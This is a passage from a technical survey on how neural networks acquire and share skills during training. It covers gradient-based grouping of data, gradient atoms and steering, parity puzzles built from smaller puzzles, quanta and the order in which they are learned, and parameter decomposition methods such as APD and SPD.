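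An inner product is also the same in both directions, but measurements often show that training on one source helps with another more than the reverse. Chen, Hu and colleagues (*Aioli*, 2024) trained small language models on mixtures of two sources, then varied the mixture for 100 steps to estimate how much training on each source lowers the loss on itself and on the other. Training on questions and answers from the website StackExchange lowered the loss on scientific papers by 0.058, but training on the papers lowered the loss on StackExchange by only 0.025.

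With code and web text, the effects shrank during training. After 2,000 steps, training on code lowered the loss on code by 0.148 and seemed to raise the loss on web text by 0.013, though the fit had a typical error of about 0.01, so the second effect may not be real. After 4,000 steps, training on code lowered the loss on code by 0.015 and the loss on web text by 0.001. An example that a model already predicts well has a small gradient, so further training can barely improve it. Two abilities may therefore stop helping each other once the model has mastered both, even if it still uses the same weights for them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicted from theory, and confirmed in a toy model, that the effect of one example on another can even change sign during training.

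The two criteria differ more clearly when inner products are negative. Suppose that a single weight raises the score of "yes" relative to "no". Training on a question whose answer is "yes" pushes the weight up, and training on one whose answer is "no" pushes it down. A step on either question makes the model worse at the other, so the shared-data criterion separates them even though both depend on the same weight. Anyone who clusters examples by cosine similarity would put the two questions in different groups and might report two mechanisms for one decision.

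### From skills to mixtures of data

Much of the research that followed *Skill-it!* grouped examples in order to choose training data. It still provides some evidence about which measure of help is more accurate. On six sets of text sources, *Aioli* compared several ways of choosing proportions with using equal amounts of each source. The Skill-It method, which uses measured help, beat equal amounts on five of the six. A method that uses inner products of gradients did so on only one, though the two methods differ in other ways. A new method that keeps re-estimating the help during training beat equal amounts on all six, as one would expect if the relations between sources change. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested a later approach to mixing data at scale, on the language model OLMo 3.

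Other researchers looked for better groups. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R&B*, clustered examples by text similarity and trained on equal amounts from each cluster. This often worked better than using categories assigned by people, but the best number of clusters varied greatly between datasets. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) reports that training on a single cluster of similar texts was not an effective way to select data, while selecting examples by patterns in the model's internal activations was. This is compatible with the *R&B* result, because Ge and colleagues trained on every cluster.

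Text similarity is a poor guide to what examples teach. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts and found little correlation between how similar the texts were and how similar their gradients were. They then clustered a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics by gradient, trained a small set of additional weights for each cluster, and sent each new question to one of them. Accuracy was 59.1%, against 53.3% for clusters of similar text and 38.3% for random ones. Some clusters spanned more than one subject, including one that combined words such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". In *Skill-it!*, Chen and colleagues clustered artificial puzzles that involved five known skills. Clustering by text representations assigned at most 39% of the puzzles to the right skill, while clustering by how their losses fell over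 ten training runs assigned 61%.

### Breaking each document's gradient into parts

All these methods put each example in one group. Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* instead describes each document by a few shared directions, called atoms.

Rosser started with Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Only 2.2 million additional weights, attached to the attention layers, changed during this training. The atoms therefore describe what the fine-tuning adjusted, which may be a small part of how the model does arithmetic or writes code. The method has five steps:

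1. Compute the gradient of each document with respect to the 2.2 million weights.
2. Correct for curvature. For each of the 136 matrices, keep only the 50 directions with the highest estimated curvature, and divide the gradient along each by the square root of its curvature λ. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale each corrected gradient to length 1 and learn a dictionary of 500 atoms, so that each gradient is approximately a weighted sum of a few atoms.
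4. Compute a coherence score for each atom, which is the average cosine similarity between the original, uncorrected gradients of the 20 documents that use it most.
5. Convert the atom back into a direction in the original weights.

Without the correction, the few directions in which the loss changes fastest would dominate every comparison. The correction can change which documents look alike. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, and two documents have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine similarity of the documents is 0.98. Dividing each component by the square root of its curvature gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a similarity of 0. Both are legitimate measures of shared learning. The inner product of the original gradients predicts the effect of an ordinary training step, and that of the corrected gradients predicts the effect of a step that goes further where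 the loss is flat. Rosser looks for atoms with the second measure but scores their coherence with the first, so a low score doesn't always mean that an atom summarises the corrected gradients badly.

Five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5. Rosser interprets them, based on their documents, as short factual answers (0.725), grammar editing (0.672), yes/no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). Only 43 atoms exceeded 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures.

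The coherent atoms correspond to types of task rather than topics, which Rosser takes as evidence that gradients reflect shared ways of computing. That may be right, but the top five also correspond to tasks with short or formulaic responses. Responses with the same form would have somewhat similar gradients even if the model computed them differently.

Some tasks appear more than once. Grammar correction has three atoms:

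| Rank by coherence | Description | Coherence | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 17 | Correction of short sentences | 0.189 | 49 |
| 36 | Correction of casual sentences | 0.116 | 70 |

Code generation has five atoms, with coherences from 0.096 to 0.201. Two are broad, and the others mostly cover database queries, short Python functions, and code for databases and websites. Rosser suggests that such atoms reflect different levels of sentence complexity or different families of programming languages. They could also result from feature splitting, since Rosser fixed the dictionary size at 500 atoms. We can't tell from the number of documents per atom whether the 49 documents with short sentences are among the 110 in the larger group, so the atoms may be nested, overlapping or separate. Repeating the search with 100 and 1,000 atoms would show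 which divisions remain.

### How the sparsity penalty changes the atoms

The dictionary depends on a penalty for using many atoms. In the standard version of this method, the algorithm chooses the atoms d and their coefficients c to minimise the following quantity, added up over all the documents:

½‖ĝ − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)‖² + penalty × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

Here ĝ is a document's corrected gradient. Rosser tried three penalties:

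| Penalty | Documents per atom (median) | Atoms with coherence above 0.5 | Atoms with coherence above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2,500 | 3 | about 20 |
| 0.1 | about 100 | 5 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the median atom is typical, a document uses about 250 atoms at the lowest penalty and about 10 at the middle one, so the number of things a document teaches depends on a penalty that the researcher sets. At a penalty of 1.0, the result would be empty for any dataset. The formula gives an atom a nonzero coefficient only if some inner product between a gradient and an atom exceeds the penalty, and these inner products can't exceed 1 because gradients and atoms have a length of at most 1. Only the other two settings are informative, and they give different numbers of coherent atoms. Values such as 0.05 and 0.2 would better test whether the grammar and code atoms are stable.

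### Steering with an atom

An atom is a direction in weight space, so one can move the model along it and see what changes. Rosser did this for five atoms, in both directions and at five strengths. About 60 of the 100 test questions for each atom invited the behaviour, and the others were neutral. A simple text search counted how often the behaviour occurred:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
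|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The highest and lowest figures are picked from ten altered models, so an increase of 5 points on 100 questions could easily be chance. The increase for bulleted lists is unlikely to be chance, and it must include answers to many questions that don't call for a list.

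The atom for bulleted lists has one of the lowest coherences of the five but the largest steering effect. According to Rosser, coherence measures only how well the documents' gradients align, while the effect of steering also depends on how much room the behaviour has to increase. Numbered lists, for example, already appeared in 58% of answers.

Low coherence may also be a poor measure of how unified the shared part of the gradients is. Suppose the gradient of every document with a bulleted list is the sum of a common part for the list format and a part for the document's subject, which is three times as long and unrelated to the other parts. The cosine similarity between any two of these gradients is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, close to the measured 0.103. Yet the common part is identical in all of them, and adding it to the weights changes only the format. Documents that consist of little more than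 "yes" or "no" have less other content, so their coherence can be high even if their common part is no more unified.

The decreases are weaker evidence than the increases. Rosser reports no comparison with random directions of the same size, and a damaged model would also stop producing a particular format. At high strengths, the model with the yes/no atom stopped making sense, which might explain the fall to 0%. When Rosser suppressed the requests for missing input, the model replied "Okay." instead. Movement in the other direction made it more verbose, so Rosser suspects that this atom controls how terse the answers are. If so, "asking for missing input" correctly describes the documents but not what the atom does.

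Steering doesn't show that an atom is a single mechanism either. The sum of two unrelated directions would also change behaviour, just as a circuit from mixed prompts can work on two tasks. Bulleted and numbered lists have separate atoms, which Rosser takes to suggest separate pathways in the weights. One could test this by moving the model along the bulleted-list atom and counting numbered lists. If numbered lists also became more common, the two atoms would probably share a mechanism for making lists, with a smaller part that chooses the symbol.

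### Changing the data and training again

Changing the training examples and retraining tests shared data more directly than steering, which changes a model that has already learned. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with a two-layer language model. They estimated which tokens in the training text promote the induction heads used in copying. When they gave those tokens no weight in training, almost no induction heads formed. When they gave them four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and the model often had three instead of the usual one or two. The same data teaches all these heads, so they count as one mechanism when grouped by shared data, however many form.

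Training data doesn't always determine which mechanism a network learns. Wang and Murfet also trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets are correct. Two rules fitted every training example: an ordering rule, which checks that brackets open and close in a proper order, and a counting rule, which checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On sequences where the rules disagree, 100 models trained on the original data followed the ordering rule 31% of the time on average. Most of the models used the counting rule, and some used the ordering rule. Adding examples that fitted neither rule but came close to a proper order lowered the average to 0.4%, while adding examples with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised it to 50%.

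Wang and Murfet had expected this second set to make the counting rule more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Instead, it made the ordering rule simpler. They suspect their prediction failed because it holds only for very small changes in the data, a limitation it shares with the inner product of two gradients.

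## Skills built from other skills: parity puzzles and number names

Wang and Murfet could tell which bracket rule their models had learned because they knew both candidates in advance. Nobody has a list of the skills that ordinary text involves. Researchers have therefore invented tasks in which they know how every skill relates to the others, so that they can find out whether networks learn skills separately or build some of them from others.

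### Parity puzzles with smaller puzzles inside

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on parity puzzles. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The puzzles in the 2023 paper that proposed quanta were independent of one another, but some of the new puzzles contain other puzzles.

Each input consists of a few control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit has a fixed set of positions among the task bits, and when it is on, the network has to give the parity of the bits at those positions. If several control bits are on, the network has to give the parity of the task bits at all their positions together. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn the positions from these.

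Suppose there are three control bits and nine task bits. The first control bit stands for positions 1, 4 and 8, the second for 2, 5 and 9, and the third for 3, 6 and 7.

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101110110 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 101110110 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 101110110 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 101110110 | all nine | 0 |

The first three puzzles are atomic, and the last is composite. A network can solve the composite puzzle by computing the parity of all nine bits directly, or by computing the three atomic answers (1, 1 and 0) and taking their parity. One mechanism uses the output of others only in the second case.

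The main experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits, with four positions per control bit, so the composite puzzle depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic puzzles and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite puzzle, typically within 200 million examples. Another 40 networks saw only the composite puzzle, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Composite puzzles made up a fifth of the mixture, so the successful networks typically needed at most 40 million of them, a fiftieth of the number the other group saw.

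Parity is hard to learn bit by bit because a network that has identified 15 of the 16 relevant positions still can't do better than chance. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the atomic parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second, so they never have to learn the parity of 16 bits directly.

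Their results show that this can't be the whole explanation. When they trained networks with a single hidden layer on the mixture, 19 of 40 still learned the composite puzzle, though more slowly. These networks have no second hidden layer in which to combine atomic answers. The atomic puzzles may have helped in another way, for example by revealing which 16 of the 64 bits matter. So even when a network needs examples of one skill to learn another, it may not use the first skill's output to perform the second.

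### Pruning one skill and keeping another

Michaud and colleagues also tried to separate skills after training. They trained networks on two families of puzzles, each with three atomic puzzles and their composite. The families use different control bits and task bits, so their skills are separate by design.

To keep only the first family's composite puzzle, they measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on that puzzle, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first. Accuracy fell quickly, so they trained the pruned networks for another 1,000 steps. That is too few to learn a composite puzzle from scratch, so a network that regains the skill must have kept part of the mechanism for it.

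Even after deleting as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the first skill, they could often still recover some of the second. Some neurons mattered to puzzles from both families. But the degree of entanglement varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some the same procedure permanently removed the second skill. Whether two skills overlap therefore depends on the particular trained network and can't be inferred from the structure of the task.

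A different kind of training separated the skills cleanly. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for 10,000 more steps on the first family's composite puzzle, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. Afterwards, they could not recover the second skill no matter how many neurons they deleted. Because the extra training changed the networks, this result shows that training can separate entangled skills, but not that the skills were separate before.

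They found no clear boundary in a language model either. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B for predicting Python code, either by attribution score or at random, and retrained it. Pruning by score gave better results at first, but after retraining the loss was about 1.30 with either method, with half the MLP neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions removed. This is weaker evidence than the parity results because the attribution scores for residual stream dimensions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect of removing them, so that part of the pruning was close to random under both methods. Long retraining can also rebuild what pruning destroyed.

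### Learning in sequence without dependence

The parity networks that learned every puzzle learned the atomic ones before the composite one. This order doesn't show that the later skill uses the earlier ones, because unrelated skills can also be learned in sequence. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. Progress on the rarer task became rapid only when the network had finished learning the common one. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, instead of ten times as long.

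Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect. In a simplified model of training, they trace it to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Suppose there are two weights, and training on the common skill pushes them by (4, 4) while training on the rare one pushes them by (0.4, −0.4). These directions are perpendicular, so progress on one skill doesn't disturb the other. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the sum, (4.4, 3.6), which includes the rare skill's full contribution. An optimiser that keeps only the sign of each entry moves them by (1, 1), which makes no progress on the rare skill. Once the push from the common skill has shrunk to (0.3, 0.3), the sum is (0.7, −0.1), and the same optimiser moves the weights by (1, −1), which is the rare skill's direction.

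The Adam optimiser, which Liu and colleagues used for the parity tasks, gave results between these two extremes in their simplified model. Tasks that did depend on one another also produced a domino effect, so we can't tell from the learning order alone whether two skills are separate or compositional.

### A unit as one step of learning

Minniti and colleagues keep the word "quantum" for a reusable computation that the network acquires in one coordinated change. Abilities belong together if the network learns them at the same time. Shared training data isn't enough, because the same documents can teach two abilities at different times. They still treat quanta as all-or-nothing and assume that each input either needs a given quantum or doesn't.

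Three things determine when a quantum arrives. Demand is the share of training examples that need it. Conditional complexity measures how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. This is the distance that the weights still have to cover, divided by the progress that the gradient of a relevant example makes in the right direction. Prerequisite order means that the network can't acquire some quanta before it has others. Among the quanta whose prerequisites are in place, the next to arrive is the one with the shortest acquisition time:

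time ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand appears in the formula because training follows the average gradient. If a tenth of the examples push the weights in a useful direction and the rest push in no consistent direction, the average push is a tenth as strong as it would be if every example pushed that way.

Minniti and colleagues give the example of x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square numbers. Suppose 40% of the examples ask for squares, with a complexity of 10, and 20% ask for eighth powers, with a complexity of 100 from scratch or 10 once the network can square. Squaring takes 10 / 0.4 = 25 units of time to learn, and eighth powers then take another 50, compared with 500 if learned directly. If only 1% of the examples ask for squares, squaring takes 1,000 units, and the network learns eighth powers directly long before that.

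With 64 independent parity tasks of equal difficulty, the network tended to learn the more common tasks earlier. The correlation between how common a task was and when the network learned it was −0.80, and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four further runs. The loss on each task dropped abruptly, but the drop in the average loss was about 23 times as wide as the drop for a typical task.

### The same functions in a different order

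Minniti and colleagues studied prerequisites by arranging parity tasks in a hierarchy. In a parent task, the network must output the parity of two bits. In a child task, it must output the NAND of the parent's answer and the parity of two further bits. NAND is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. For example, if the parent's bits are 1 and 0 and the child's own bits are 0 and 1, both parities are 1, so the child's answer is 0. The network receives all the bits and a task label, but not the hierarchy or the parent's answer.

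They then varied only how often each task appeared in training and recorded which of the two the network learned first. They counted a task as learned once performance on new inputs stayed above a threshold for five evaluations in a row.

| Frequency of child tasks relative to parents | Pairs in which the child came first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

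When parent and child tasks were nearly equally common, the network learned every parent before its children. When child tasks were five times as common, it learned about three quarters of them before their parents. These children can't have depended on a parent skill the network hadn't yet learned, so in this run they are separate units. The functions to be learned were the same throughout, so if a unit is whatever the network learns in one step, the relations between units depend on the training data as well as on the functions.

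The opposite inference, that a network builds children from their parents because it learns the parents first, is less secure. Minniti and colleagues tried to reproduce the network's overall loss in two ways, one treating each child as a separate unit and the other counting a child as learned only once its parent was learned. When children were five times as common as parents, the first was closer, with a typical error of 0.070 bits against 0.136. When the frequencies were nearly equal, the two gave identical results because every parent had been learned before its child, so the loss provides no evidence that the children use their parents' answers. The parents may have been learned first just because the parity of two bits is easier to learn than a function of four.

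In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, frequency alone explained 91% of the variation in learning times (on a logarithmic scale). Adding depth as a predictor raised this to 93%, with each extra level adding about 14% to the learning time. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as a mild slowdown from depth rather than a strict prerequisite, and say it doesn't show that the network internally reuses the answers to parent tasks.

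### Finding units in a network that names numbers

In the parity experiments the researchers had defined the candidate units themselves. For a test without that help, Minniti and colleagues trained a small three-layer transformer to turn digits into English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". It learned from only 300 numbers of one to six digits. To find its units, they used checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

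1. For every word to be predicted, every layer and every interval between checkpoints, estimate how much the training update to that layer lowered the loss on that word, using the inner product of the word's gradient and the average gradient.
2. Search for a group of predictions that improved at the same times. A candidate unit consists of a yes-or-no list of predictions and a curve that records when they improved.
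3. Subtract that unit's contribution and search what remains for the next one.
4. Stop when the next unit would explain less than 3% of the layer's original total of squared values.

Take three predictions and two periods of training:

| Prediction | Early improvement | Late improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The squares add up to 40. The best first unit contains A and B, which improve by an average of 4 early and 1 late, and it explains 85% of the total. The best second unit contains B and C, with an improvement of 1.5 late, and explains a further 11%. B belongs to both units, so the method allows overlap. A third unit, containing only C, would explain 0.6%. A limit of 3% gives two units, a limit of 0.5% gives three, and a limit of 15% gives one.

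In the number-naming network, the 3% rule produced 13 units, five in the first layer and four in each of the other two. A 1% rule produced 22 from the same measurements. Minniti and colleagues used the 13 to interpret the network and the 22 to study the order of learning in more detail. The order was less sensitive to the rule than the number of units. The network tended to learn units with a higher ratio of demand to complexity earlier, with correlations of −0.77, −0.78 and −0.74 under rules of 1%, 3% and 5%. However, these figures come from a single training run, and complexity was estimated only roughly, from the number of groups of MLP weights that took part in learning each unit.

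The units also explain less because they are assumed to be all-or-nothing. On new numbers, the 13 units explained 53%, 53% and 45% of the squared improvements in the three layers. A standard decomposition into 13 parts that allowed graded and negative values explained 75–79%. Negative values matter because about a fifth of the total effect consisted of updates that made a prediction worse, which a yes-or-no list of predictions that improve together can't represent.

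### Three hundred forty six

Minniti and colleagues then built a smaller network out of the 13 units. Each unit has a gate, which determines when the unit is active, and three "writers", which add fixed patterns to the running result. Four links pass information from earlier units to later ones. They trained it to reproduce the changes that the transformer's layers make at 200 points during the transformer's training.

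The finished model has 36% as many parameters as the transformer. When both received the correct preceding words, they predicted the same next word 84.7% of the time. The smaller model was right on 86.3% of words and the transformer on 93.1%. The gap widened when each had to produce a whole name from its own earlier words. The smaller model then got 45.7% of names right and the transformer 70.3%.

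On 346, both models give the right name. The units that are active at each step overlap in a sensible way:

| Output | Active units | Of these, also active for "six" |
|---|---|---|
| three | 4 | 3 |
| hundred | 3 | 0 |
| forty | 5 | 2 |
| six | 4 | 4 |
| end of name | 7 | 1 |

"Three" and "six" share most of their units, as expected of two words that each name a single digit, but "hundred" shares none with "six". All three units for "hundred" become active again at the end of the number name.

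The descriptions of single units are less convincing. Minniti and colleagues chose them from a list of properties and tested them on new numbers with the F1 score, which is 1 if the unit is active exactly when the description applies and lower otherwise. Only six of the 13 units reached 0.7. One unit is described as active when the next word names a single digit, but it is also active for "forty". Another is described as active just after the start of the name or when the number has three digits. Such a unit may combine two skills, or the list may have lacked the right description. A unit's activity also doesn't reliably show what it contributes, since some active units add nothing to the output.

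A number such as 3002 requires the model to skip the empty places, but no writer handled zeros reliably (the best F1 scores were 0.12 to 0.25). The transformer also made its largest errors on these numbers. It may not have learned this skill from 300 examples, or it may spread the skill over several parts that the method doesn't group.

Minniti and colleagues also wrote a program for naming numbers, which divides the task into 20 units with 25 dependencies. They trained a new transformer both to name numbers and to match the program's stages layer by layer, and the share of correct names rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. The layers of an otherwise identical transformer trained only on the names did not match the program's stages. So a network can learn this division of the task, but ordinary training didn't lead to it.

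Nobody has yet checked whether a second training run would produce the same 13 units or the same four links. They might differ, because the overlap between skills in the parity networks changed with the random starting weights. Switching off all four links lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points, which shows that this model uses them. Researchers would have to intervene in the transformer itself to show that it does anything similar.

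### Do language models learn the parts first?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* examines the same question in language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running" and another puts text in capitals. Their composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model and recorded when the model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

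Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, even though the models came from four families with different training data. Copying came first, then simple operations on text, and later translation and multi-step arithmetic. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three.

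All three of those reversals involve finding a first letter. They may be an artifact of the test, because the simple task asks for the first letter of a sentence, while the composite tasks use single words. The simple task may therefore be harder than the composite tasks that are supposed to contain it.

Models would also tend to learn composite tasks later even if they never combined simpler skills. Suppose a model forms "-ing" words correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so both simpler skills pass the 80% threshold before the composite task does. The researchers say explicitly that the dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not what happens inside the models.

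The agreement between models also depends on the definition of emergence. When the researchers recorded when each model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach 80% of a very low best score early without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but the common order is then the order in which tasks reach a certain level of performance, which may not be the order in which single mechanisms form.

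Another result does suggest that composites have something in common beyond their parts. The researchers summarised each task by the model's average internal state when it was about to answer correctly. They then used the learning curves of tasks with similar summaries to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop. Predictions from all the other tasks followed the real curves well. Excluding the other composite tasks raised the average error in every model, by 13.5 percentage points overall. One possible reason is that the models also have to learn to chain operations, which no simple task tests.

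Earlier training can change when these tasks emerge, as conditional complexity would predict. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logic before it saw any English. The model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English to reach an average of 80% on 17 of the tasks than a model that started from random weights. The comparison included only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%. Two other kinds of artificial data had much smaller effects by the end of training, so the kind of earlier training matters. Yet, as with the single-layer parity networks, the training that made a skill easier to learn wasn't an obvious part of that skill, since forming a plural, for example, hardly involves logical derivation.

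*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes a closer parallel to the parity puzzles. One group of language models first trained on separate examples of the component skills, and another on the same number of composite problems with a matching number of reasoning steps. Both groups then trained on composite problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The first group did better at every amount of initial data. This supports teaching the parts first, but the difference was less extreme than in the parity puzzles, where networks that had not learned the parts learned nothing.

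### Several steps inside one sudden improvement

If a unit is whatever arrives in one step, identifying one depends on recognising a single step. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden improvement on a task isn't enough to tell whether it reflects one reusable computation or several partial or joint ones.

Whether a loss curve shows the separate steps of learning depends on how the task combines its parts. For NAND, the loss is about 0.81 bits when a network has learned neither input, 0.5 when it has learned one, and 0 when it has learned both. In one of Minniti and colleagues' networks, the loss on such a task fell to about 0.5 after the network had learned one input, stayed there for thousands of steps, and then dropped again. With parity, a network that has learned three of the four atomic answers can still only guess on the composite puzzle, so its loss there stays at 1 bit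 until it has learned the fourth. Someone looking only at that curve would count four separately learned answers and a way of combining them as one unit.

Scoring can hide gradual progress too. One of the copying tests in the language-model study counts a copy of a string like "gTpigTHK" as correct only if all eight letters are right. If the accuracy for each letter rises steadily from 80% to 98%, and errors are independent, the share of perfect copies rises from 17% to 85%. The study's checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, so two skills that emerge between the same two checkpoints appear to emerge together. In the number-naming network, three of the 13 units made nearly all their gains in the first saved interval.

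*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* reveals some of these steps by splitting each token's loss by direction in weight space. The researchers tested this method on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268, the model has to add 5 and 6 for the tens digit, and also carry a 1 from the sum of 7 and 8. Grouping predictions by their total loss during training separated them by digit position, but not by whether they involved a carry. Even in the best group for carrying, only 51% of the predictions involved a carry, roughly what one would expect by chance. Grouping by the loss along single directions produced a group in which 97% did, and this group contained about three quarters of the relevant carries.

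A prediction can therefore belong to one group for its digit position and to another for carrying. The researchers normally use the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, but a set of random directions also produced a group in which 90% of the predictions involved carrying. Random directions were much worse at detecting abrupt changes late in training, which appeared in 3% of their groups, compared with 36% of the groups from the usual directions.

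In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with grammatical themes. Two of these groups lay on opposite sides of one direction. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar phrases, such as items in lists. When the loss on one group fell, the loss on the other tended to rise. These may be two competing skills, or one mechanism that distinguishes the two kinds of phrase. The method only forms groups of at least 300 tokens from a sample of 12,600, so it can't detect a skill that few of these tokens require.

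Splitting the loss by direction doesn't separate two skills that arrive at the same time along the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that comparing total losses can also group skills that appear simultaneously. Separating them would require changing the trained network, for instance by disabling whatever computes one atomic parity and checking whether the network still solves the other atomic puzzles and the composite one.

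## Splitting a language model's weights and deciding which parts belong together

To disable one skill without disabling another, researchers need to know which weights implement each. In parameter decomposition, they write a network's weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that most are unnecessary for any one input. This applies the shared-parameters criterion directly, because two inputs share a mechanism if the network needs the same part for both. Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens by shared weights, but their clustering put each token in a single group. In a parameter decomposition, an input can need hundreds of parts, each of which can also be used for many other inputs.

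### Why look for mechanisms in weight space

Braun and colleagues argue that training gradually builds a network's mechanisms into its parameter vector, so the space of such vectors is a natural place to look for mechanisms. The full vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so other vectors could do part of what the network does. A mechanism can also be spread over several layers, as in their example of the blue sky, and still be a single vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives another reason to look there. Some researchers find features in a network's activations, then use the weights to calculate how strongly one feature affects another. When the directions of several features overlap, all of them contribute to that number, so it mixes the real connection with interference.

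There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, however, so the parts have to meet further conditions before they can count as mechanisms. Braun and colleagues set three: the parts add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible on any input, and each part is as simple as possible. (They call the first condition faithfulness. It concerns the weights themselves and is different from the faithfulness score of a circuit.)

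Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) starts with many parts, each the size of the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, then runs the network with only the k parts that have the highest estimates. Training adjusts the parts until this reduced network reproduces the original output. It also penalises parts that occupy many layers or whose matrices have high rank, meaning that it takes many rank-one matrices to build them.

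Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network passes five inputs through a bottleneck of two numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting matrices, can return at most two parts here. APD returned five, one per input. Their directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity 0.998), but they were about 11% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also contained traces of a second function. This happened more often when the neurons were divided between two layers.

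APD takes a lot of compute, and it requires the researcher to choose k, which nobody would know for a real language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both obstacles. Its method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents, and small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on every input. During training, SPD multiplies a subcomponent with an importance of 0.3 by a random number between 0.3 and 1, while one with an importance of 1 stays fully on. The network's output has to stay the same, and a penalty pushes all the importances down. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

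SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones. But a mechanism that spans several layers or has rank above one now consists of several subcomponents. In the test networks it was obvious which subcomponents belonged together, so the SPD paper left the grouping step implicit.

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed a tiny model that copies a token in two steps. In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it moves. They found a single subcomponent in five of the model's six query, key and value matrices and 11 in the sixth, probably because the sixth has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

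They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport. The model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so by this test, recalling the sport from the athlete and the athlete from the sport depend on different mechanisms.

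### Four conditions and a lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach up to a whole language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They say that components are good candidates for a network's mechanisms if they meet four conditions:

1. Parameter-faithful: the components add up to the network's weights.
2. Minimal: as few components as possible matter for the output on any one input.
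3. Mechanistically faithful: the components that matter on an input give the right output together with any selection of the others.
4. Simple: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

The words "any selection" make the third condition much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues use the example of a lookup table to explain why they need the stricter condition. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights for every text in the training data, chosen only to give the network's original output on that text. Each set counts as needed only on its own text. One more part, which isn't needed on any text, contains whatever must be added to make the total equal the real weights.

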